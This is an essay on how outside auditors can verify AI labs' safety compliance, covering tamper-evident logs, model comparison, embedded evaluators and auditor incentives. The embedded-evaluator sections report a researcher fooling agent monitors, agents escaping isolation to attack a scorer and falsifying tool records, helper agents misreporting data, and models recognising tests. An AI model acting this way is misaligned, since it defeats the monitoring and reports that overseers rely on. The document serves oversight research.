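| Comparison of released and evaluated models | Auditor | The lab, if it controls the reference copy | The auditor's samples | The reference copy must be | High if the auditor tests as an ordinary customer |

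A record can be very hard to forge and still reveal little. For example, an electricity bill may show that a data centre was busy in March, but not whether it ran a biology test. A chat message is easier to alter, but it might show that an engineer warned a manager that the test was late. Because chat messages can be ambiguous, the auditor should read the surrounding conversation and ask the people involved what they meant.

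For the release on 12 March, the best evidence of when the lab ran its test would probably be a job record that the auditor obtained directly from the cloud company. The raw transcripts could then show which test the lab ran, and a re-run could show whether the reported score was plausible. To fake all three, the lab would need the cloud company's cooperation, a large set of invented transcripts, and a model that produced similar answers when the auditor tested it.

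Re-running a test cannot show that the lab ran it before release. If an auditor tests the March version of a model in October and gets the score the lab reported, someone at the lab may still have invented that score and happened to be right. A re-run also requires the lab to have kept the right version of the model. The auditor can arrange this in advance by having the lab store the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and provide a hash of them, which the auditor can later use to check that the weights haven't changed.

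Repeated evaluations need an allowance for ordinary variation, as Olken's roads did. Suppose a model answers 41 per cent of 200 questions correctly, and the auditor draws 200 new questions of the same difficulty. If nothing has changed, there is a 95 per cent chance that the second score will fall within about 10 percentage points of the first. A second score of 46 per cent would not be evidence of falsification, while a score of 65 per cent would need an explanation. Using more questions narrows this range.

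### Comparing the released model with the evaluated one

A lab could run every required test on one version of a model and release another. The evaluation records would be accurate, like Volkswagen's laboratory results, but they would describe a model that customers never used. An auditor can look for this by asking both versions the same questions many times and comparing the answers.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a two-sample test, a statistical method for judging whether two sets of data come from the same source. Language models often give different answers to the same question, so one mismatch shows nothing, and the auditor has to compare the whole pattern of answers. The paper comes with a public dataset for developing such tests. It contains a million responses from five models, including some from compressed or watermarked versions and some from commercial services.

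As a simplified example, suppose the auditor compares only refusals, sending a dangerous request 200 times to each version. The evaluated version refuses 180 times and the released version 150 times. If both had the same underlying refusal rate, a gap this large would occur less than once in 10,000 comparisons. The auditor could be confident that the two versions behave differently, but not that the lab has deceived anyone.

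*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the method to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide access to well-known models. It tested eight model configurations from three providers on four sets of questions. On mathematics and science questions, the answers from one provider's supposed GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed significantly from those of the official models. A separate technique that identifies a model from characteristic features of its responses broadly supported these results.

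The researchers warned that a service can pass the test without providing the right model, because the test covers only the questions sampled. For example, two models may answer mathematics questions identically but differ on biology. The test can also raise false alarms. At the 5 per cent threshold the researchers used, an auditor who made 20 independent comparisons of identical models would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. An auditor who makes many comparisons should use a stricter threshold or repeat any test that shows a difference.

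The method is harder to apply to a lab than to an unofficial seller. A researcher can compare the seller's answers with those of the official service, but an auditor of the official service needs a trustworthy copy of the version the lab evaluated. The evaluated and public versions may also differ for good reasons. OpenAI's framework, for instance, calls for capability tests on a version that almost never refuses, and that version should behave differently from the public model on dangerous requests. The auditor would have to compare the public model with the version tested with the release safeguards in place, or ask the lab to document every change between the evaluated and public versions.

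The auditor should test the public model through an ordinary customer account. A lab that knows which requests come from the auditor could treat them differently, and the result would then have the same weakness as Volkswagen's laboratory test.

### How a tamper-evident log works

A tamper-evident log is a record built so that an outsider can detect later changes or deletions. The usual method is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash is computed from its contents and the previous entry's hash, so changing one entry changes every hash that follows.

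A toy version calculates each log entry's code by multiplying the previous code by 31, adding the new test score, dividing by 997 and keeping the remainder. The first entry uses zero as the previous code. Suppose a lab logs three test scores, and somebody later changes the second from 63 to 47 to bring it below a safety threshold of 50.

| Entry | Original score | Original code | Altered score | New code |
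|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| 2 | 63 | 337 | 47 | 321 |
| 3 | 48 | 525 | 48 | 29 |

The third score is the same in both versions, but its code has changed from 525 to 29. The toy rule has only 997 possible codes, so a forger could easily find an altered entry with the same code. Real systems apply a cryptographic hash function to the whole entry, including the date and the model version. These functions have so many possible outputs that nobody can realistically find a match.

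The chain alone doesn't stop the lab from changing the log, because whoever controls the log can recalculate every code. Someone outside the lab has to hold an earlier code. If the lab gave the auditor the code 525 on 31 March, it can't later present the altered log as the original. The lab can still change anything logged since it last sent a code, so sending one every hour leaves much less room for rewriting than sending one every quarter. The lab should also send the same code to several outsiders, so that it can't show different logs to different people.

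The auditor can hold the code without seeing confidential test results. The lab can keep the full log and reveal it only during an audit, when the auditor can recalculate the chain. The method therefore takes fairly little work and is easy to reconcile with secrecy.

A hash chain can show that a log entry hasn't been changed, but not that it was true when someone wrote it. If an engineer runs a test that scores 63 and enters 47, the chain will preserve the false score, and later checks will still pass because nobody has changed the log. The chain also won't reveal a test that nobody logged. To check an entry, the auditor needs another source, such as the raw output, a witness or a re-run. Automatic logging can prevent typing errors and casual falsification, but the auditor then has to check who controls the logging software.

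### Attestation and compute accounting in 2026

Hardware attestation could make it harder to enter a false result. A chip uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a statement identifying the software it has loaded. An auditor who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature to confirm that a genuine chip loaded a particular program. If that program runs the evaluation and signs the result, an engineer can't simply type in a different score.

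Chips with this feature are already on sale, including some of Nvidia's processors for data centres. But a valid signature doesn't show that the program runs a proper test on the right model, so the auditor must still examine the program. The signature also doesn't show what other machines were doing. The lab or its cloud company physically holds the hardware, so it has more opportunities to attack a chip than an outsider would.

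Compute accounting compares the work a lab's chips could have done with the jobs in its records. For example, a lab with 10,000 chips could get 7.2 million chip-hours from them in a 30-day month. If recorded jobs used 6.5 million and the chips were idle or under repair for 500,000, 200,000 chip-hours remain unexplained.

If a lab's compute records leave 200,000 chip-hours unaccounted for in a month, that gap is too small to hide a training run that used 2,000 chips all month, which would need 1.44 million chip-hours. But an evaluation that needs 400 chip-hours could fit in it 500 times. Compute accounting is therefore much better suited to finding a large hidden training run than a hidden evaluation, and it can't reveal a skipped evaluation. It depends on a complete list of chips, including any the lab rents from several suppliers, and on thorough tracking of their use, which varies between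 labs.

Brundage and colleagues use a scale of four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit can provide. At AAL-1, the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at AAL-4, the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that AAL-1 was the peak of current practice and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They called for research and pilot projects to change this.

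Attestation and compute accounting might eventually help auditors reach those levels, but in 2026 neither is ready to verify a whole lab's conduct. A lab could start sending log hashes to an outsider much sooner, since that requires no special chips. An auditor can also request job records directly from cloud companies if the lab agrees to release them. For machines the lab owns, there may be no outside supplier with a second copy, so the auditor would need access to the lab's own systems.

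## What can evaluators working inside a lab detect?

An auditor working outside a lab depends on its staff to find and hand over the right records. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators have much the same access as employees and usually work in the lab's offices. They can watch a system run, question the people who built it and follow up on an odd answer the same day. METR carried out the first two such assessments of AI labs in 2026, one at Anthropic and one, with the AI safety group Redwood Research, at OpenAI. Both found facts that an auditor working outside the lab could hardly have found. But neither checked whether the lab was following its safety framework or set out to catch staff hiding something.

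### Three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing part of the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher played a misbehaving agent and disabled or fooled the monitors "with modest effort", according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

Charnock and colleagues report that some agent activity never reached a monitor and that fairly simple attacks fooled the monitors that did run. METR called one flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Another came from a bug, which Anthropic fixed less than 24 hours after METR identified it.

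Interviews and policy documents probably wouldn't have revealed the bug. Anthropic's staff could have told an auditor in good faith that they monitored this activity, and the documents might well have described the same monitoring. If Anthropic had publicly promised to monitor all its agents, the bug would have unintentionally made that promise false. Access to live systems therefore seems especially useful for finding deviations the lab itself has missed.

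METR added, however, that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. An AI agent does much of its planning in its chain of thought, where a monitor may be able to read it, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did. This is less reassuring about employees, who can plan to switch off a monitor without writing anything down.

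The exercise was also narrow. Charnock and colleagues point out that METR's account of it mentions no test of what happens after a monitor raises an alert. At OpenAI in June, a security alert reached responders, but the evaluation continued. Evaluators who checked only whether the alert went off would have counted that as a success.

### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices to study how the agents had behaved. They planned a two-day visit at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in total. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August.

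The extra visits gave the investigators much better evidence. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They questioned how OpenAI had built this set and noted in a draft that it was incomplete. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used an unauthorised message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts. If the investigators had left after two days, they would have based their findings on less than a quarter of that total.

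The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. But they could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and made inaccessible to its own researchers too. They had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems themselves, so in this respect they had less access than many employees.

They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through the message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. But the findings about the records are the most useful to an auditor.

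To find out how complete the transcripts were, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They estimated that the transcripts contained slightly over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Some of the rest was lost when the agents' computing environments reset, and some transcripts ended early.

This is a good test of completeness because it starts from the board's own messages, but the estimate is rough. If the investigators had traced 91 of the 100 messages, the true missing share could plausibly have been anywhere from 5 to 16 per cent. The test also covers only activity that produced a message on that board, so it would not detect missing parts of a transcript if the agent never posted about what it did there.

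The investigators judged that agents missing entirely from the transcripts accounted for well under 5 per cent of the activity on the board. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had. This evidence makes it unlikely that OpenAI held back a large group of active agents. It is weaker evidence against a small, careful omission, because a short gap in a transcript could look much the same whether a technical fault or a person caused it.

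The investigators also found that agents had falsified tool records in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent. These records show what commands an agent ran and what results came back. The agents falsified them as an experiment in deceiving the scorer, and every case the investigators found was small and obvious. METR expects that the true share was somewhat higher, because its automated search missed some known cases and better forgeries would be harder to notice.

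These false records complicate an auditor's work even at an honest lab. Forging a full transcript normally takes a person a lot of effort, but an agent may be able to falsify its own while it works. The agents showed no apparent tendency to falsify their chains of thought, so an auditor could compare an agent's reasoning with its recorded actions. That comparison would be less useful if future agents learned to falsify both.

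The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. About 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack had also been running Sol. METR noticed no cases of its own agents lying to it, but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

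OpenAI and the investigators agreed in advance on seven questions, all about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. The scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how good its internal investigation was and whether there was a wider pattern of incidents. The investigators therefore had no mandate to establish why the evaluations had continued after the June alert, or whether OpenAI had broken its own framework.

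OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published version, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. It also acknowledged that concern about discouraging labs from inviting investigators in future had affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers can't see what the report would have contained without that concern.

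### What four labs told METR in writing

A questionnaire requires much less access. For its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report, METR sent detailed questions to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI about what their models could do, how staff used them and how the companies monitored them. The labs also gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. The table, based on METR's summary of its evidence, separates what the companies reported from what METR tested.

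| Question | Information from the labs | METR's own tests |
|---|---|---|
| What can the agents do? | How staff use agents internally | Six sets of standard tests and eight open-ended tasks |
| Do agents take harmful actions? | Incidents reported privately to METR; results of the labs' own tests | Cheating that METR saw in its own tasks |
| Do models need to write out their reasoning? | Details of model design; statements about training | Tests without written reasoning; experiments on misleading reasoning |
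| Does monitoring work? | Descriptions of the monitoring systems and of misleading reasoning they had observed | The three-week exercise, at Anthropic only |

METR could check the answers about capability fairly well, because an evaluator with access to a model can run new tests on it. It had much less evidence about monitoring. METR's summary mentions no inside test of the monitors at Google, Meta or OpenAI, so the answers about monitoring there seem to have rested mainly on the companies' descriptions. Another lab could have had a monitoring gap similar to the bug at Anthropic, known nothing about it and answered every question honestly.

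Evaluators can also miss a mistake because of how they word a question. The labs stated that they did not intentionally train their models' reasoning to look legible. Anthropic could truthfully say this even though it had accidentally exposed some reasoning to the reward function. It would be better to ask what information the reward function receives, who last checked this and when. An auditor could then ask to see the record of that check.

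Questionnaires still have some value for compliance reviews. An auditor can ask several labs the same question and later compare their specific, dated answers with other evidence. To mislead the auditor, a lab would have to put a false statement on record or visibly avoid the question. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR didn't need the labs' approval to publish, although it removed some supporting context without marking each omission.

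### Choosing the access

Charnock and colleagues group the evidence available to embedded evaluators into infrastructure, staff and documents, and recommend using all of them. In the example of the model released on 12 March, an evaluator with access to all three could check the computing records, the engineer's account and the minutes without waiting for the lab to supply them.

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators should have the same access as the lab's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. The lab should grant requests for more information by default and explain any refusal. This default would be useful even when the lab refuses a request. If the lab withheld the records of one release but supplied those of nineteen others, evaluators would know to look harder at that release, although the reason might still be innocent.

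An evaluator with the same access as an employee can still be misled, because a lab can hide things from its employees too. If two managers conceal from the internal risk team that a test was skipped for a model release, an evaluator with that team's permissions may not find out either. She would need the right to investigate further, for instance by examining the managers' messages or tracing the model's computing jobs. Even access to live systems would help little if nobody thought to look at that release.

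Live testing can trigger false alerts or disrupt real work, so a lab may reasonably want to label the evaluators' activity in advance. But staff or software could then treat that activity differently because of the label. A lab could reduce this problem by telling a few people who respond to alerts about the test, while hiding the label from the systems under examination.

### Time on site

A fixed visit is easiest to plan, but the evaluators may run out of time just as they find something. A flexible visit can continue until they have answered the agreed questions, but its cost is harder to predict. Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence because monitoring, permissions and models at AI labs change often. The US nuclear regulator already stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and the regulator of national banks keeps staff on site at institutions with more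 than $500 billion in assets.

Suppose a lab switches off a monitor for 30 days and keeps no record of it. If a three-week visit by evaluators and the 30-day lapse each fall at random during the year, they have only about a 14 per cent chance of overlapping. A team that works in the lab all year would be present during the lapse, though it would still have to notice it. The team's advantage over visitors is smaller when the lab keeps reliable records, because evaluators who arrive later can read about the lapse.

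Long stays can also make evaluators less independent, because they may come to like the people they work with or start to share their assumptions. Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the lab periodically review the findings. Rotating the evaluators would also help, but each new evaluator would have to learn the lab's systems.

If a lab can't host evaluators continuously, the timing of their visits matters. A lab that chooses the timing may invite them mainly when it expects a good result. Regular visits prevent this, but staff can prepare for them unless some are unannounced. Visits can also follow events such as a serious incident or a large increase in a model's abilities, but evaluators then depend on the lab to report the event, and a lab that is hiding an incident won't report it.

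### Redaction and escalation

Some information in an evaluator's report should stay confidential. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed letting a lab redact material that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged or confidential to a third party. The lab could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Charnock and colleagues support a narrow right to redact and want evaluators to state whether any redaction affects their conclusions.

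Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a lab block publication of the findings while still disclosing that the assessment took place. This might persuade reluctant labs to take part, but it would greatly weaken the public evidence. If labs used the clause mainly after bad results, the published assessments would make the industry look better than it was. Readers would at least need a list of every assessment that ended without a report. Charnock and colleagues themselves recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly and keep editorial control.

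Evaluators must also know whom to tell when they find something serious. Charnock and colleagues recommend telling a named senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, and then the board or another oversight body if the problem remains. They found no such formal process in METR's public account of the Anthropic exercise, although Anthropic acted quickly on some findings.

If senior managers are involved in the concealment, the first report may give them time to alter the evidence. An evaluator who suspects this should be able to secure copies of the records and go directly to the board. Charnock and colleagues consider escalation to a government body important but leave it for a later step, because labs may be less willing to accept it while assessments remain voluntary.

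### How the presence of evaluators changes behaviour

Charnock and colleagues warn that staff who know an evaluator can read their messages may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluator can't see. The evaluator would then miss important discussions even with a complete copy of the official channel. If messages about releases dropped suddenly after the evaluator arrived, that might be a reason to ask questions, but it wouldn't show what people had stopped writing.

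Employees may also tell an evaluator things over lunch that they would not put in a formal statement, including worries they have not raised with management. This trust takes time to develop, which is another argument for longer stays.

Nobody has measured how these effects balance out at AI labs. A lab might clean up its practices before a short visit, as kitchens in Maricopa County seem to have done before scheduled inspections. Keeping this up for a year would be harder, and if the lab managed it by reading every alert on time, the evaluators' presence would have improved safety. Even then, it would be a mistake to assume that the lab behaved just as well before they arrived.

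AI models can react to evaluation as well. During the training of OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent, according to research that Charnock and colleagues cite. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one reason not to rely on pre-release tests of the final version. Evaluators inside the lab can also examine earlier versions and records of the model's ordinary work.

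### What the labs have done since September

Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators in September 2026. In Charnock and colleagues' summary, he described them as key to verifying that labs follow their stated safety practices. He promised them "ongoing access". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then also promised independent evaluators employee-like access.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving this access to a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm. A Japanese news article, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), put the METR team at six people. They have company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's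 own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR team's risk analysis.

That is a big improvement on one researcher for three weeks. The team could follow a release from the first test to the final decision, which would make it much harder to invent the earlier steps afterwards. Whether it does depends on how it spends its time. A risk assessment estimates how dangerous the models and their uses are, and the team could do that well without checking every commitment in Anthropic's framework.

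On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can bring out this behaviour, whether it happens during internal use and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

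However, Apollo describes its access as "scoped", which suggests something narrower than Altman promised. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz hoped that the pilot would lead to wider access. His criticism seems fair, because outsiders can compare Altman's public promise with OpenAI's practice, which so far falls short.

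Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that new arrangements for embedding evaluators in labs "may not amount to much" if evaluators have too few resources or labs give their findings little weight. Apollo wants evaluators to test specific safety claims and publish whether the evidence supports them. A compliance review could use the same approach, treating the commitments in the lab's framework as the claims to test.

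### What each AI Assurance Level should detect

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much more an auditor needs to detect deliberate deception. The table summarizes the levels.

| Level | Typical length | Should detect | May miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring conflicts between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment |
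| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment or collusion among several parties |
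| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

For the release on 12 March, an AAL-1 auditor would probably accept the manager's slide. An AAL-2 auditor could interview staff and see release checklists and samples of the testing logs, so she could well discover the late test if she examined that release and the records had not been falsified. An AAL-3 auditor could review the release decision while the lab was making it. At AAL-4, several independent teams would also have tamper-evident logs, verified hardware and unannounced inspections.

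The step from AAL-2 to AAL-3 matters most for detecting hidden deviations. An AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving her and that the areas she samples are representative. As an example of a conclusion at this level, Brundage and colleagues describe an auditor confirming that a lab followed its release procedure for a particular model. Because that conclusion assumes nobody set out to deceive the auditor, it does not rule out a cover-up, though a reader could easily think it does.

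AAL-2 is supposed to detect a lab that reports only its favourable results, but a lab may do this deliberately and withhold the others. The claim is therefore more convincing for labs that select results carelessly than for labs that organise to deceive.

Neither of METR's completed engagements fits a single level. The researcher at Anthropic could test live systems, which is more access than AAL-1 usually gives, but spent only three weeks on part of one safeguard. The investigators at OpenAI read raw reasoning from about 1,300 agents, but OpenAI chose the data and limited the questions. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are long enough for AAL-2, and METR's continuing access at Anthropic could move towards AAL-3. To reach that level, the evaluators would need authority to examine any system or decision, and visibility across the whole company.

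Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 could become practical by mid-2026. With enough investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, though they considered both dates uncertain. They roughly estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–$600,000, AAL-2 about $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. The computing for METR's six days at OpenAI cost about $400,000, so a thorough search of agent transcripts could use up most of an AAL-1 budget before staff costs.

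The descriptions of what evaluators can detect at each level are expert judgements. Brundage and colleagues do not give a detection rate for any level, so "most concealment" at AAL-3 could mean 60 per cent or 95 per cent. One way to start measuring the rate would be to plant false records and skipped steps for evaluators to find. Six people with employee-like access might find nearly all the careless errors and still miss a deviation that three managers had agreed to hide.

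## Will an auditor paid by the lab report what it finds?

An evaluator who discovers that a lab skipped a test still has to decide whether to report it. If the lab chose her, pays her and can decline to hire her again, she has a reason to call the skipped test a technicality or leave it out of her report. If she leaves it out, outsiders know no more than if she had never found it.

As with the publicly known gaps at AI labs, the chance that a deviation is disclosed is d × r, where d is the chance that the auditor finds it and r is the chance that the finding becomes public. Suppose an auditor finds 80 per cent of a lab's deviations and half of her findings become public. The public then learns of 40 per cent of the deviations. Better access that raised d to 90 per cent would increase this to only 45 per cent, while better terms that raised r to 90 per cent would increase it to 72 per cent.

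The share of findings that remain in the report after redaction, r, depends on the lab as well as the auditor. If she includes 80 per cent of her findings and the lab redacts a quarter of those, r is 60 per cent. It is probably lowest for the findings that would embarrass the lab most.

### An experiment with factory auditors

The best evidence on how payment affects reporting comes from Gujarat, India. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict, because an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and the regulator could take away its certificate for a false report.

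Plants and auditors told researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as $200. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were probably reporting measurements they hadn't taken.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. The researchers left 240 plants under the usual system. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of the other 233 and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were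 closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also took measurements at plants under the usual system. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of it, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings.

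The table covers all the pollutants. Its figures are calculated from the differences that Duflo and colleagues estimated, so they are approximate.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to the colleges | 44% | 39% |
| Readings over the limit, according to the auditors | 16% | 33% |
| Violations auditors reported for every 100 the colleges found | 35 | 86 |

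The last row roughly measures d × r. It can't separate d from r, because an auditor who never took a sample had no finding to suppress. An audit fee that is too low can therefore reduce d as well as r.

Some firms audited plants in both groups during the same year. These firms were also less likely, by about 18 percentage points, to report compliance at plants under the reform, so the reform did not work merely by attracting more honest or skilful firms.

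Pollution at the reformed plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little reason to fear an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

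The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much any one of them contributed. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests the bonus helped. But all the reformed plants switched to the bonus at the same time, so this evidence is weaker than the main result.

Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. An auditor could take a higher fee without reporting more accurately if nobody repeated the measurements, and a plant could still look for a lenient auditor if auditors weren't assigned at random. They add that two years may be too short to reveal new forms of corruption, such as collusion between the auditors and the people checking them.

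### Payment, training and team composition

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined almost 17,000 audits of working conditions at nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. One company carried out all of them, usually for a multinational that bought the suppliers' goods. The average audit reported 6.5 violations. The study compared audits of the same supplier over time to rule out fixed differences between suppliers.

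| Feature of the audit | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| The team included someone who had audited the supplier before | 4% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| Each extra training course taken by the best-trained member | 2% more |

More experienced teams also reported more violations, although each extra year of experience added less. General education made no clear difference, but training in auditing did. An AI lab's auditors may therefore need training in how to investigate as well as technical qualifications.

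These findings are weaker than Gujarat's, because nobody inspected the suppliers again to find out how many violations there really were. A lower count could mean that the auditors missed more, reported less or had less to find. For example, suppliers might tend to pay for an audit after they have fixed their problems.

The 8 per cent difference is also much smaller than the effect in Gujarat. The experiment there changed several things besides who paid, and a global auditing company with many large clients may have more to lose from a false report than a small local firm. But reputation isn't a reliable safeguard, since the risk of losing it didn't prevent Arthur Andersen's audit failures.

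### Who sets the terms at AI labs

The table sets out the main arrangements for outside review of AI labs. In all of them, the lab chooses the auditor.

| Arrangement | What the auditor examines | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Whether the lab substantially complied with its framework | The lab publishes a summary and a redacted copy |
| White House accord | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work | The auditor reports to a committee of the lab's board |
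| METR at Anthropic | Risks, with nearly the access of Anthropic's own risk team | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Seven agreed questions about the agents | The investigators published, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four agreed questions about whether models undermine control | Apollo reports publicly and may explain the limits of its work |

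The Illinois law bars a lab from making an auditor's payment depend on the result of the audit, but the lab can still hire a different auditor the following year. An auditor with a $1 million annual contract that expects four renewals would lose $4 million in expected revenue if the lab replaced it. The ban is useful, but it doesn't remove this larger incentive to please the lab.

In its October announcement, Anthropic set a stricter standard, saying that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. The hardest case may be a large consulting firm such as Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, because such firms can sell many other services to the companies they assess. If all business between the two were disclosed, readers could judge for themselves whether the firm depends on Anthropic. The oversight trust also has the power to approve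 reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which gives someone other than management a say in the choice.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest, observing cooling-off periods and timing publication. Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work is especially useful. If OpenAI withheld the records of a training run, for instance, Apollo could tell readers that its conclusions did not cover that run.

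Labs' own frameworks commit them to little independent checking. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for governance was 20 per cent, although a company that adopted the group's best practices would have scored 75 per cent. These scores measure written commitments, and a lab may do more or less than it has written down.

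Anthropic's policy at that time committed the company to an outside review roughly once a year of whether it had followed its main procedures, but not of the substance of the outcomes. A reviewer could therefore report that the biology test for the release on 12 March was late, but not that it was too weak to bring out the model's abilities. Anthropic has also worked with METR on several reviews of its Risk Reports. Those reviews can address the substance of a risk but need not check compliance.

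Each company that signed the White House accord has until 31 December to hire its own auditor. By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI had named evaluators in connection with the accord. OpenAI's four are METR, Apollo, Goodfire (which studies the inner workings of AI models) and Transluce (which builds tools for understanding how they behave). According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. The review could show whether the tests are good, but not whether OpenAI always ran them when its framework required.

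The accord lets auditors bypass management, because the board committee that receives their reports must ensure that the company fixes any problems, according to Mascellino. This would help most if the committee also chose the auditor and set the fee. Otherwise, the auditor still depends on managers for next year's contract.

### Changing the auditor's incentives

Paying auditors from a central fund would be the easiest part of the Gujarat reform to copy. If six labs each paid $1.5 million a year into the fund, its administrator could buy six audits at $1.2 million each and spend the remaining $1.8 million checking the auditors' work. The administrator would have to pay auditors enough to do a thorough audit. The fund would do little good if each lab could still pick the most lenient auditor.

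Random assignment would prevent that, but it requires several auditors who can do the same job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Only a handful of organisations have worked inside AI labs, and they specialise in different things, so a random draw might send a biosecurity group to examine monitoring software. A more practical version would draw at random from the auditors qualified for a particular task. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's systems, as auditors of AI labs do.

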